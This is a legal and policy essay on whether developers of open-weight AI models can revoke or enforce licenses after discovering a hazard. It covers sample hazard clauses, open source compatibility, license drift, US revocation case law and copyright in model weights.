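Some licenses appear to give the licensor a legal basis for shutting off a model remotely. Clause 7 of the OpenRAIL-M licenses reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise". The version for BigCode, a project that builds models for programming, has the same words in the copy in AboutCode's license database. Google's terms for the older Gemma models go slightly further, since Google need only reasonably believe that somebody is in violation.

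These clauses permit the licensor to act but give it no means of acting on an ordinary weights file. The right has some use where the licensor already has a connection to the running model, for example if the user runs it on the licensor's servers or through an application that connects to those servers. It might also help a licensor that built a technical lock into a future model, because a user who accepted the license could hardly claim to be surprised by the lock. Even then, the clause covers only use that violates the license, so the licensor could not invoke it just because the model turned out to be hazardous.

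*BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a commentary by the drafters of the first OpenRAIL license, describes the restrictions as a deterrent even when nobody enforces them, but warns that they may not be enough on their own to prevent misuse of openly released models. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) wondered how far the drafters had wanted to express ethical concern "as opposed to really going after unethical uses", and thought that they could have done much more in the terms.

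CreativeML OpenRAIL-M also asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. A developer could use this to recall a model by publishing a repaired version, announcing it, and treating continued use of the old one as a breach. This would influence companies that track their licenses and want to comply. But "reasonable efforts" is vague, and a company that has spent months fine-tuning the old version might reasonably say that it cannot switch immediately. The repaired version would also have to be a usable replacement for the old one. A later version of the license, OpenRAIL++-M, drops the duty. According to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL use that later version.

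### What a hazard clause would have to settle

A license could end permission on the discovery of a hazard if its drafters wrote in such a trigger before release. For a model with possible cyber capabilities, the clause might run like this in plain words:

> 1. Your permission ends if CAISI or the UK's AISI publishes a finding that this model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without step-by-step human help. The tests may include tools and further training that cost up to $10,000.
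> 2. We will post the finding at a fixed web address on the day it appears. You must stop sharing the model at once and stop using it within 14 days.
> 3. The same rules apply to any model that you or others make by training, compressing, merging or editing these weights.
> 4. Within the 14 days you must delete every copy and send the notice to everyone you gave one to. The body that made the finding may let named researchers keep theirs.
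> 5. If you paid us, we will refund the unused part of your fee. Paying customers whose services protect human life may continue for up to 90 days.
> 6. You must include these terms whenever you pass on the model or a derivative.

Most of the difficulty is in the first paragraph of the sample clause. If the licensor made the finding itself, it could end permission almost at will, and a company that profits from the model would have reason not to investigate thoroughly. A competitor would have the opposite incentive. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 were informative, but few developers would agree to let a rival end their users' licenses. A government body has no product to sell, but the dispute over Fable 5 showed that a government can act on reasons it does not publish, so the sample clause requires a published finding. Both bodies named in the clause got new names and somewhat different missions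 in 2025, so a real contract would need to provide for successors.

The clause also needs a capability that somebody can test, and its wording determines which studies of GLM-5.3 would count. CAISI's ranking does not establish that the model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's browser tests would not count because they used known flaws. The Epoch AI study of unshipped Firefox fixes is harder to classify. Its cost was well within the clause's limit, but Mozilla already knew about the flaws, while most Firefox users did not and had no protection against them. A drafter would have to decide whether "unknown" means unknown to the software's maker or to the public. CAISI or AISI would then have to run its own test, because the clause does not name Epoch.

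A developer can easily notify users of a gated download because it has a list of recipients. For openly published weights, it can only post the finding and hope that platforms and journalists spread it. Fourteen days is a compromise, since a shorter period leaves less time for misuse but could break products that people depend on, and many users would miss the notice anyway. Cooley already advises companies to prepare contingency plans for changes in an open-weight model's license terms or availability.

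The rule on derivative models is deliberately broad because a narrower one would let people evade it by making a trivial change to the weights. But it would also cover some harmless models. A small version compressed to translate menus on a phone, for example, might have none of the dangerous ability. The drafter could let makers of such models ask for exemptions, but somebody would then have to test thousands of derivatives. Someone who had merged four models would also lose the whole product if the license for one of them ended.

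A deletion duty is hard to check because companies keep backups and the licensor cannot see their disks. Complete deletion would also hurt cyber defenders, so paragraph 4 lets the testing body make exceptions. These exceptions leave more copies in existence and give that body more work.

Paying users have the strongest claim to extra time because they have a contract and have probably built something on the model. But that contract is also an easier place for the developer to put a hazard clause. Moonshot already requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement for K3, and could add the clause there without changing the public license. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Few people can run a model that large at home, so requiring large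 hosts to stop serving K3 after a finding would affect many more users than notifying individual downloaders. The agreement would not cover smaller hosts.

### Why the clause would fail the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, reviews licenses against criteria called the Open Source Definition. Among other things, a license must allow people to modify the material and distribute the results, and must not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. The sample clause fails the first requirement as soon as a finding appears, because nobody may then modify or share the model. It also treats groups differently by giving some paying customers extra time and exempting named researchers. A milder clause that ended permission only for security work would discriminate against a field of activity. Similarly, the OpenRAIL licenses don't meet the definition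 because they forbid particular uses.

Michael Dolan, a senior legal executive at the Linux Foundation, argued in August 2026 that the definition has no rule about when a license may end. He was defending OpenMDW 1.1, whose termination trigger for copyright suits had met resistance on OSI's review list, and he noted that OSI had approved several licenses that end when the user sues. Fontana (2026), a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI board member, answered in *For Approval* that OSI also requires a license to provide "software freedom" and can reject one on that ground even if it breaks no specific criterion. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, described software freedom as the ability to do anything one wants with the software, subject to a few conditions that indirectly help the shared stock of software to grow.

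A hazard clause would do much worse on that test than OpenMDW. Users can keep an OpenMDW license by not suing, but under a hazard clause, someone else's test result would end the license even for users who had done nothing wrong. Open Source For You reported that OSI had not yet reached a decision on OpenMDW. If lawyers on the review list object to a trigger that depends on the user's own conduct, they are unlikely to accept one that does not.

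A clause can fail the open source definition and still be lawful. Meta's Llama license also fails it, and many people still use Llama. But the developer would have to give up the "open source" label, and some customers would choose a rival's model under MIT or Apache instead. Fontana told TechTarget that custom licenses with elaborate use restrictions create legal risk because their terms are unfamiliar and hard to interpret. Company lawyers would worry much more about a clause that could end a product in 14 days.

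### How license terms disappear downstream

Even a well-drafted clause can influence only people who know about it. Researchers use the term "license drift" for the loss of license conditions as people pass models on or build them into other products. Jewitt and colleagues measured it between models on Hugging Face and the programs on GitHub that use them. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 22, 2025. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them. They checked the structure of the code to confirm that each program ran the model and did not just name it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 code repositories.

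Jewitt and colleagues counted 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5%, as violations of the model's license. In 85% of these violations, the model had an AI-specific license such as Llama's or OpenRAIL and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licenses led to a repository with a license of the same kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a violation. Jewitt and colleagues treat AI-specific licenses as requiring every application to include the model's original terms. When they applied the European Commission's table of compatible licenses to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier study it was 1.1%. They argue, fairly, that the older tables overlook terms specific to AI. But many of these programs probably download the model from Hugging Face when they run, and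 a programmer who puts an MIT license on such a program has licensed the code, not the weights. The study is better evidence that applications leave out the original terms than that a third of these programmers broke the law.

License changes between a model and its derivatives matter more for withdrawal, because a derivative contains its parent's altered weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, compared the licenses of parent models and their derivatives. Derivatives of Google's Gemma models that carried a different license from their parent most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither license has Google's use restrictions or termination clause, although Google's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the restrictions and a copy of the agreement. The study concludes that the pull toward openness outweighs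 developers' fear of legal enforcement.

A wrong label may not legally free anyone from Google's terms, but a person who downloads a mislabeled derivative sees a short permissive license and has no reason to look for a termination notice from Google. Paragraph 6 of the sample clause would depend on the same people who now leave out Google's terms. Many of these mistakes would be easy to correct. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool that could suggest a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts it found between models and repositories, so a platform could run a similar check when somebody uploads a derivative.

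## When do courts let a licensor take back a license?

The MIT license leaves open whether a developer can revoke it. Under US law, that usually depends on whether the developer received anything in return for the license. If it received nothing, it can generally revoke, although a user who has come to depend on the license may have a defense. Courts developed these rules in disputes over radio jingles, a spreadsheet and stock-trading software, so they apply to AI models only by analogy. They also matter only if copyright protects model weights, which is disputed.

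### Permission given for nothing

Open model licenses are nonexclusive, meaning the owner keeps the copyright and can give the same permission to any number of people. US courts recognize such licenses even when they are unwritten, because an owner who knowingly lets somebody use a work has in effect permitted it. Most revocation cases concern these unwritten, or "implied", licenses. What the owner gets in return for a license, such as money, work or a promise, is called "consideration", and it turns a bare permission into a contract.

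The rule that a license without consideration (something of value given in return) is revocable appears in a footnote to Judge Phillips's opinion in *Avtec Systems, Inc. v. Peiffer* (1994). Jeffrey Peiffer, an Avtec employee, wrote a program that simulated satellite orbits. Avtec used it in sales demonstrations for years, while Peiffer secretly let another company sell it. Both sides claimed the copyright. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the trial judge had misapplied the test for ownership and sent the case back. Phillips added that if Peiffer turned out to be the owner, any implied license Avtec held was "revocable absent consideration". The appeal did not depend on this guidance to the trial judge, but later courts cited the footnote as authority. Under that rule, a developer that got nothing for publishing a model could withdraw its permission at any time.

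The Fifth Circuit applied the rule in *Carson v. Dynegy, Inc.* (2003), in an opinion by Judge Benavides. William Carson scheduled energy trades for Dynegy and, largely in his own time, wrote a spreadsheet that prepared bids to sell electricity. He encouraged colleagues to use and adapt it. His managers nominated him for a cash award, picked him for a bonus and recommended him for promotion, but fired him over an unrelated matter before he received any of these. Months later, he demanded that the company stop using the spreadsheet, and eventually he sued. The trial judge counted the expected rewards as consideration. Benavides disagreed, because Dynegy could dismiss Carson at any time and so had never bound itself to give him anything. Any license was therefore revocable, and Carson had revoked it by complaining and suing. He still lost his copyright claim, because the company had relied on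 his permission.

A developer that publishes a free model often has hopes like Carson's. It wants attention, customers or new staff, but nobody who downloads the file has promised to provide them.

Judge Baer's opinion in *Keane Dealer Services, Inc. v. Harts* (1997) shows how easily such a license can be created and ended. The bank Lehman owned an automated trading program. Smith Barney bought Lehman's retail branches in 1993 and began to run the program as well. Lehman's lawyers knew, answered questions about it and decided not to object. Kevin Keane, who had helped to write the program, later bought the rights from Lehman, and his company sued Smith Barney. Baer held that Lehman's silence had amounted to a license. If Smith Barney had given nothing in return, the lawsuit would count as revocation, but only for use after the date of the suit. Likewise, a developer that revoked a model license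 could not turn people's earlier use of the model into infringement.

### Permission that somebody paid for

Paying users are in a much stronger position. In *Lulirama Ltd, Inc. v. Axcess Broadcast Services, Inc.* (1997), Axcess had paid a company more than $100,000 over about three years to write advertising jingles. After a dispute over undelivered songs, the company sued for infringement and argued that filing the suit had revoked any license Axcess held. Judge King disagreed because a license with consideration is a contract. If the licensor could abandon its obligations at will and without notice, it would have promised nothing. She also found no sign that the parties had meant the license to be terminable at will, so a contract that expressly allows termination at will might be treated differently.

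The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for software in *Asset Marketing v. Gagnon* (2008). Kevin Gagnon wrote six custom programs for a marketing company that paid him over $2 million in four years, $250,000 of it for custom software and computer classes. As the relationship ended, he demanded $1.75 million for the right to keep using the programs. The court held that the company already had an unlimited license, which was irrevocable because it had paid. Judge Smith stressed that Gagnon had delivered the programs without any limits on their use. Gagnon needed to make clear that he wanted to keep control, and saying so after the company had decided to end his services was too late. A developer that sells a customized model and wants the right to recall it should therefore put that right in the contract before delivering the weights.

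Payment does not always make a license permanent, however. Mimi Korman wrote a jingle for a Florida radio station in 1978 for a fee, and the two never agreed how long the station could use it. She heard the station still playing it in 1993 and later sued. Section 203 of the Copyright Act lets authors cancel most licenses during a five-year window that opens 35 years after the grant, even if they had agreed not to. The trial judge thought this section protected the station's license for 35 years. In *Korman v. HBC Florida, Inc.* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit held that section 203 gives authors an extra right and does not guarantee users 35 years, so the owner may end a license of indefinite length earlier if state contract law allows it. The Ninth Circuit had decided the opposite in 1993.

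This matters for the MIT License because it does not state how long the permission lasts. Even if a court found that a user had given consideration, the developer could argue that state law lets it end an open-ended license, perhaps after reasonable notice. Section 203 itself is of little use to AI developers. The window for ending the license on a model released in 2026 would open in 2061, and the section excludes works that employees make as part of their jobs, an exclusion that probably covers most commercial models.

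### Is a free public license a bargain?

The best authority for treating a free download as an exchange between licensor and user is Judge Hochberg's opinion in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote model railroad software and offered it as a free download under the Artistic License. This open source license requires people who share modified versions to credit the project and describe their changes. Matthew Katzer's company allegedly copied some of the files into a commercial product without crediting the project or describing its changes. Katzer argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest for copyright to protect because he gave the code away.

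The Federal Circuit rejected that argument. A programmer who shares code may gain market share, a reputation or free improvements from experts he has never met. Hochberg described compliance with the license terms as consideration that deserves as much legal recognition as a fee. On this view, someone who downloads a free model and follows its license has given the developer consideration, so under the reasoning in the jingle and custom-software cases the developer could not simply revoke the license.

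But Jacobsen was trying to enforce his license, so the court did not decide whether he could have revoked it. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning in Carson's case. Carson wrote his spreadsheet to impress his managers and win promotion, and his hopes did not count as consideration because the company had not bound itself to anything. Jacobsen's hopes of attracting collaborators were no more certain. The best distinction is that the Artistic License required users to do specific things that could help him attract them. The credits in each copy pointed new users to the project's website, and the description of changes let Jacobsen see what others had done with his code.

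The MIT license requires much less. A person who passes on the model must include the copyright notice and license text, and a person who only runs it owes the developer nothing. Somebody who publishes a derivative of GLM-5.3 with Z.ai's notice attached gives the company some publicity, and so could rely on Hochberg's reasoning. A hobbyist who runs the model at home could hardly do so. The publisher might still lose, because a court could treat the notice as a condition of a gift rather than as consideration for the license. Still, the logic of these cases suggests that the same license would be revocable for the hobbyist and irrevocable for the publisher, which would be an odd result.

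### Users who have relied on the permission

Carson and Keane both lost because of estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on conduct that others have reasonably relied on. Benavides set out four things that a user must prove to defeat a copyright claim this way:

1. The owner knew what the user was doing.
2. The owner meant the user to act on the owner's conduct, or behaved so that the user had a right to think so.
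3. The user did not know the true facts.
4. The user relied on the owner's conduct and suffered for it.

Dynegy met all four. Carson had urged colleagues to adopt the spreadsheet, let several people have the password, and never corrected those who thought a team had made it. Benavides followed an earlier case in which Detroit had replaced its old system with a program that a staff lawyer had written. The lawyer tried to withdraw permission about three years later, but that was too late. In Keane's case, Smith Barney showed that it could easily have bought a license or written its own program if it had known that anyone would object. Baer refused to treat its reliance as ending on the day of the lawsuit, since that would have made the defense useless. Keane had bought Lehman's rights and so was bound by Lehman's earlier silence, which suggests that a company that buys an AI developer would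 also be bound by the developer's assurances.

A company that has built a product on an open-weight model would easily prove the second element, because the developer published the weights with a text inviting everyone to use and modify them, which is far more than silence. The fourth should also be easy to prove if the company spent months fine-tuning the model and turned down alternatives.

The other two elements are harder for the company to prove. A developer knows that many people have downloaded its model but usually not who they are. The court in Benavides distinguished a case in which an owner's silence created no estoppel because the parties had no existing relationship. Most downloaders have no such relationship with the developer. The company must also show that it was ignorant of the true facts. Dynegy's staff did not know that Carson claimed to own the spreadsheet, whereas a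 downloader can read the owner's name in the license. The company would have to argue that it did not know the developer intended to revoke the license, or had the legal power to do so. That argument seems reasonable, but it extends the test beyond what these two courts decided.

Each user also has to prove estoppel separately. A person who saved the weights last week and hasn't used them has little to lose, and someone who downloads them after the developer announces a revocation can hardly claim to have been misled. An earlier warning may have a similar effect. Baer distinguished a dispute over vinyl records because the defendants there had notice that their license might end. The word "revocable" in Stability AI's license could likewise weaken a user's claim that they relied on permanent access.

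For a developer worried about a dangerous model, this defense mostly protects the wrong people only if safety requires everyone to stop using the model. Established businesses have the strongest claims, and they are also the users the developer can most easily persuade to switch. An attacker has a weak claim, but the developer would have to identify and sue the attacker before that mattered.

### Conditions and promises

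A license can also end, or fail to cover a particular use, because the user broke its terms. The effect depends on whether the broken term was a condition or a promise (a "covenant" in legal terms). A condition limits the permission, so anyone who copies the work without meeting it infringes copyright. Breaking a promise is only a breach of contract, and the permission continues unless the licensor has a right to end it.

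This distinction decided the appeal in the model railroad case. The Artistic License allowed people to modify and distribute the code "provided that" they did certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition. The appeals court held that copying without the credits was outside the license. If the terms had been only promises, Jacobsen might have won nothing, because both sides admitted that his financial loss might be impossible to calculate. Other wording can lead to the opposite result. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* contrasts the decision with a 1998 case from New York, where the law presumes that terms are promises. The court in that case treated the duties to pay royalties and credit the author as promises.

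Careful wording cannot turn every rule into a condition, though. MDY Industries sold Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard, the game's owner, banned such bots. Running a game copies its code into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that players who used Glider were copying without permission. MDY admitted that its customers broke the rules but said they had only broken a promise, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011).

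In December 2010 the Ninth Circuit agreed with MDY on this point. It held that the use of bots was not closely enough tied to copyright to end the player's license, according to a client summary by the law firm Reed Smith (2010). The court worried that otherwise an owner "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement", a passage quoted in a mailing list post, *MDY v. BLIZZARD* (Terekhov, 2010). MDY still lost on another claim, because Glider evaded the game's detection system.

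Under the bot case, license terms for AI models fall into two groups. Rules about copying and sharing the weights, such as keeping a notice or passing on the license, can work as conditions if they are drafted that way. Rules about what people do with a running model, such as a ban on cyberattacks, look much more like Blizzard's ban on bots. A court would therefore be less likely to find copyright infringement when someone breaks a rule of the second kind, which covers the misuse that safety researchers worry about most.

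A termination clause gives the licensor a way around this problem. Once the licensor has validly ended the license, further copying is unlicensed, whichever kind of term the user broke. A hazard clause should work the same way, because it sets when the permission ends and does not regulate the user's conduct. Carnes noted in the Florida jingle case that parties are free to agree to end a license earlier.

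### Termination for breach in practice

The best-known termination clause in open source software is in the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use GPL software, and may distribute it if they supply the license text and offer the source code. Under version 2, someone who distributes the software without meeting these conditions loses the license automatically. People who received copies from the violator keep their licenses as long as they comply.

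Harald Welte, who worked on the firewall code in Linux, tested the GPL's automatic termination clause in court in 2004. Sitecom, which sold network routers, offered software containing his code on its website without the license text or source code. A Munich district court granted an injunction and upheld it that May. The court accepted automatic termination as valid under German law, partly because a violator could regain the license at any time by complying. The injunction only stopped Sitecom from distributing the code in breach of the GPL, so the company could resume distribution if it followed the terms.

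In 2010, a US court went further and permanently barred Westinghouse Digital Electronics from distributing software that violated the GPL. The company sold televisions containing BusyBox, a set of software tools. Erik Andersen, a BusyBox developer, and the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy had sued it and 13 other companies for distributing the tools in breach of the license. The Conservancy's *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010) describes the injunction as the first of its kind in the US. According to Out-Law News, the court also awarded $90,000 in damages and ordered Westinghouse to hand over its remaining televisions with the software.

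The judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end, because Westinghouse had stopped taking part in the lawsuit and the plaintiffs won by default, as the Conservancy's president explained in *More GPL Enforcement Progress* (2010). The judgment also did not keep the code offline. Courthouse News reports that a successor company, which had not been a party to the case, later reposted BusyBox on its website.

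Both cases show that courts will act against an identifiable business that distributes software in breach of its license. The plaintiffs wanted the companies to comply. They were not trying to withdraw the software from the public, and everyone else kept permission to use the same code.

### Resale rights in Europe

European law limits a licensor's control over copies that it has sold. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a company that resold other businesses' Oracle licenses. Oracle let customers download its programs and charged a fee for the right to use them indefinitely. The court treated this as a sale of the copy, so Oracle could not prevent the buyer from reselling it if the buyer made its own copy unusable. The next owner could then lawfully use the program.

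This reasoning probably does not apply to free model downloads. The download in Oracle's case was also free, but the customer had paid a fee that reflected the economic value of the copy, while someone who downloads GLM-5.3 has paid nothing. Oracle also sold a right to use its software for an unlimited period, unlike Llama's license, which lasts only until termination. The ruling could matter for a company that pays once for permanent use of a model, but it concerned computer programs, and a court would have to decide whether model weights count as a program.

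### What it cost to try

A licensor with a plausible legal argument may still find revocation too expensive. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, discovered this in January 2023. Since 2000 it had let other publishers use its core rules under the Open Game License. The license was perpetual but not expressly irrevocable, and it allowed people to use any "authorized" version of the text. In a leaked draft of a new license, Wizards declared the old one no longer authorized and demanded royalties from the largest publishers.

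The legal argument rested on that one word. Ryan Dancey, who had led the creation of the license at Wizards, disputed the argument, saying that the company had never reserved a power to de-authorize the license. Wizards had also told users years earlier that they could keep using an old version if they disliked a new one. Publishers who had built businesses on that assurance would have had a good estoppel argument.

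No court had to decide, because customers and publishers reacted first. Players cancelled subscriptions to the company's online service, and the rival publisher Paizo announced a replacement license that more than 1,500 publishers said they would support. Wizards then offered a milder draft that still ended the old license, citing the need to act against hateful content as a reason. In the company's own survey, 88% of respondents said they did not want to publish under the new draft. On January 27, about three weeks after the leak, the company left the old license in place and also released the core rules under a Creative Commons license that it could not revoke.

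An AI developer with published evidence of a serious hazard would probably get more sympathy than a games company that had first asked for royalties. But it could expect the same suspicion about its motives, especially if it sold a newer model that users would have to buy instead. Businesses would also wonder which license it might revoke next.

### Three models under the same rules

Suppose Z.ai, Google and Meta each discovered a serious hazard in a model they had published and wanted everyone to stop using it. Under US law, each company's right to revoke its license would likely depend on the license's terms.

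| Model and license | Can the developer revoke if the user has complied? | What can it do about a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, MIT | Possibly, against users who gave nothing and have not relied on the model | Sue people who share the model without the notice |
| Gemma 4, Apache 2.0 | Very probably not | Sue people who share the model without meeting the conditions |
| Llama 4, Meta's license | Probably not | End the license and require deletion |

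Z.ai would have the most room to argue that it can revoke its license, because the MIT license does not promise that the permission will last. Its case would be strongest against a private user who had built nothing on GLM-5.3, and weakest against a company with a finished product and a record of what it had spent. The MIT license also lets users sublicense the model, so a company that kept its permission might claim it could still pass the weights to others, which the cases do not settle. Because Z.ai is a Chinese company and the license does not specify a governing law, a court might first have to decide whether American rules apply.

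Google's position with Gemma 4 is much weaker because Apache 2.0 makes the copyright license perpetual and irrevocable. Google could still argue that a promise without consideration does not bind it. A user would reply that estoppel protects people who relied on the word "irrevocable". Property law may also support the user. *Implied Copyright Licenses* (2014), a scholarly article, observes that property rules generally require a written grant to make a permission irrevocable, and Apache's grant is in writing. Apache uses the words "provided that" to attach conditions to sharing the model, but someone who only runs Gemma 4 privately has almost no terms to breach.

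Meta's Llama license looks more like an ordinary contract than the MIT license does. Users accept the agreement, promise to follow the acceptable use policy and agree to cover certain legal claims against Meta. Those promises are better evidence of consideration than MIT's notice requirement. A user who complies therefore has a stronger argument against revocation under the Llama license than under MIT, even though the Llama license is restrictive. It also gives Meta no right to terminate because of a hazard alone.

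If Meta ended a user's license for breach, the user could not easily argue that they had relied on keeping it, because the terms they accepted warned of termination. Meta would still have to identify the user and prove the breach.

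## Can a revoked license be enforced against people who hold the weights?

A developer can usually enforce the end of a license against a company that accepted its terms and can be located. To enforce it against anyone else, the developer needs a copyright in the weights, which it may not have. The usual rules on revocation assume that copying the weights without permission is unlawful. If copyright does not protect the weights, people never needed permission to copy them, and revoking it does not make copying unlawful. The developer must then rely mainly on contract law, which binds only those who agreed to the contract.

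### Did a person write the weights?

US copyright law protects original works created by humans. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested that rule by trying to register a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused, the courts upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so his case did not settle how much copyright requires.

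Humans contribute to model weights only indirectly. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the UK High Court noted that the weights start as random values and that engineers specify the goal of training. Engineers choose that goal and the data, but not the individual numbers. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) likewise observes that nobody individually writes these models. Chambers and Partners' legal practice guide, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), concludes that trained weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright and that bare numerical values are unlikely to qualify for a patent.

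The cost of training does not help the developer claim copyright in the weights. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* calls the weights the largest single capital investment in building a model. But in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright requires some creativity, however much work and expense went into the product.

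Weights may also fall outside copyright because they have a practical function, and the Copyright Act does not protect any process, system or method of operation. A developer could answer that the Act protects computer programs, which are functional too. It defines a program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. Weights arguably fit that definition because they determine what the model does, but they also resemble data that a separate program reads and multiplies. A court could reasonably choose either description.

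The best argument that copyright protects model weights compares training with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. AI developers also make choices when they select and mix the training data, write example answers, and decide which behavior to reward. A small model that one team fine-tuned on its own carefully written examples would make a better test case than a huge model trained on most of the public internet.

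The comparison with photography is limited because a photographer can see roughly what the camera will record, while a developer may not foresee what training will produce. Z.ai, for example, did not intend the large gain in exploit-writing that GLM-5.3 acquired in training. Unintended results make it harder to argue that the developer determined what the weights express, though they do not rule out authorship, since painters also produce some effects by accident.

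Chambers and Partners note that human-written code, configuration files and documentation may have their own copyright protection. These files often come in the same download as the weights. A developer could enforce its copyright in them, but a user could delete them and run the weights with other software.

### Protection outside the United States

British law protects machine-made works more readily. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. An AI developer fits that description well, but would still have to show that weights are an original literary work, which is difficult when no human made the creative choices. In 2024 the government consulted on abolishing the rule on computer-generated works.

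The European Union has a separate database right, which rewards investment and does not require creativity. It covers collections of independent items that users can access individually, and it lets the maker prevent others from extracting a substantial part. A single model weight means almost nothing without the others, so it is hard to call the weights independent items. The EU's top court has also held that the investment must go into obtaining existing material, not creating new data. Training creates the weights, so the money a developer spends on it may not count. The right is reserved for makers based in the EU, which would exclude Z.ai and Meta unless a European company in the group had made the model.

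### What Getty and GEMA decided

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on what a model contains. Both cases concerned the copyrights of people whose work was used in training, and neither court had to decide who, if anyone, owns the weights.

Getty Images sued Stability AI over the photographs used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts at issue. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright. It did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored any of its pictures.

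Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), she accepted that training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but found that the finished model did not store the photographs. The weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She was deciding whether the weights copied Getty's photographs, so that phrase doesn't settle whether weights have a human author.

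Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge also held that offering the weights for download in the UK, and people downloading them there, counted as importing them. If a developer had copyright in its weights, someone abroad who uploaded them might therefore infringe it under British law by supplying unlicensed copies to people in Britain.

In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she called the point novel and important and said reasonable lawyers might differ on it. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

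A Munich court reached a different result for OpenAI's language models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, complained that the models could reproduce nine song lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' answers. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the models' parameters embodied them. It held that storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers were both unlawful, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory stresses that the decision covers only those nine lyrics. The decision was under appeal as of August, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

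The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion held no copies, while GEMA had evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce particular texts. A model can learn general patterns from most of its training data and still memorize a few items. Even if the weights contain a song, the songwriter owns that part, so its presence gives OpenAI no right to enforce against someone who copied the weights.

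An adviser to the EU's top court has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion also concerns copyright in other people's work.

### Contracts over something nobody owns

A developer without a copyright can still ask users to sign a contract. The leading American case for enforcing such a contract is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM, with a license that limited buyers of the cheap version to noncommercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Judge Easterbrook assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but enforced the license anyway. He reasoned that the contract did not create a private copyright, because a contract binds only the people who make it, while a copyright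 binds everybody.

That reasoning answers an objection called preemption. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, states may not create rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Someone who refuses to delete a model could argue that the developer is using a contract to gain control over copying that Congress withheld.

Some courts have accepted similar arguments. The website Genius published song lyrics that it did not own, under terms that banned commercial copying, and accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was really trying to control copying. In 2024 Judge Alsup, of a federal court in California, dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts.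 X did not own its users' posts, and Alsup thought that its terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

A hazard clause would be easier to defend than either company's terms, because the developer would be acting on a published safety finding, while Genius wanted to protect its traffic and X wanted to sell access to its data. Courts might also treat the clause's duties differently. A duty to warn customers would probably survive even in New York, because it is not close to copyright's control over distribution, as a ban on sharing the model is. A duty to stop running the model falls between the two, because copyright does not normally cover private use, but running a model copies the weights into a computer's memory.

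The developer must also prove that the user agreed. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded a free program from a page that showed the license terms only if they scrolled below the download button. The Second Circuit held that they had not accepted the terms. A gated download avoids this problem by making each applicant click to accept. A license file stored with the weights is much weaker evidence of a contract because the user may never open it.

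### People who got their copy from somebody else

Easterbrook remarked that someone who found ProCD's disc in the street would not be bound by its license, though copyright law would still restrict copying of the program on it. A person who downloads weights from a mirror, a copy posted by someone else, is in much the same position because they made no agreement with the developer. The downloader can ignore the revocation unless copyright protects the weights, in which case they need a license even without an agreement.

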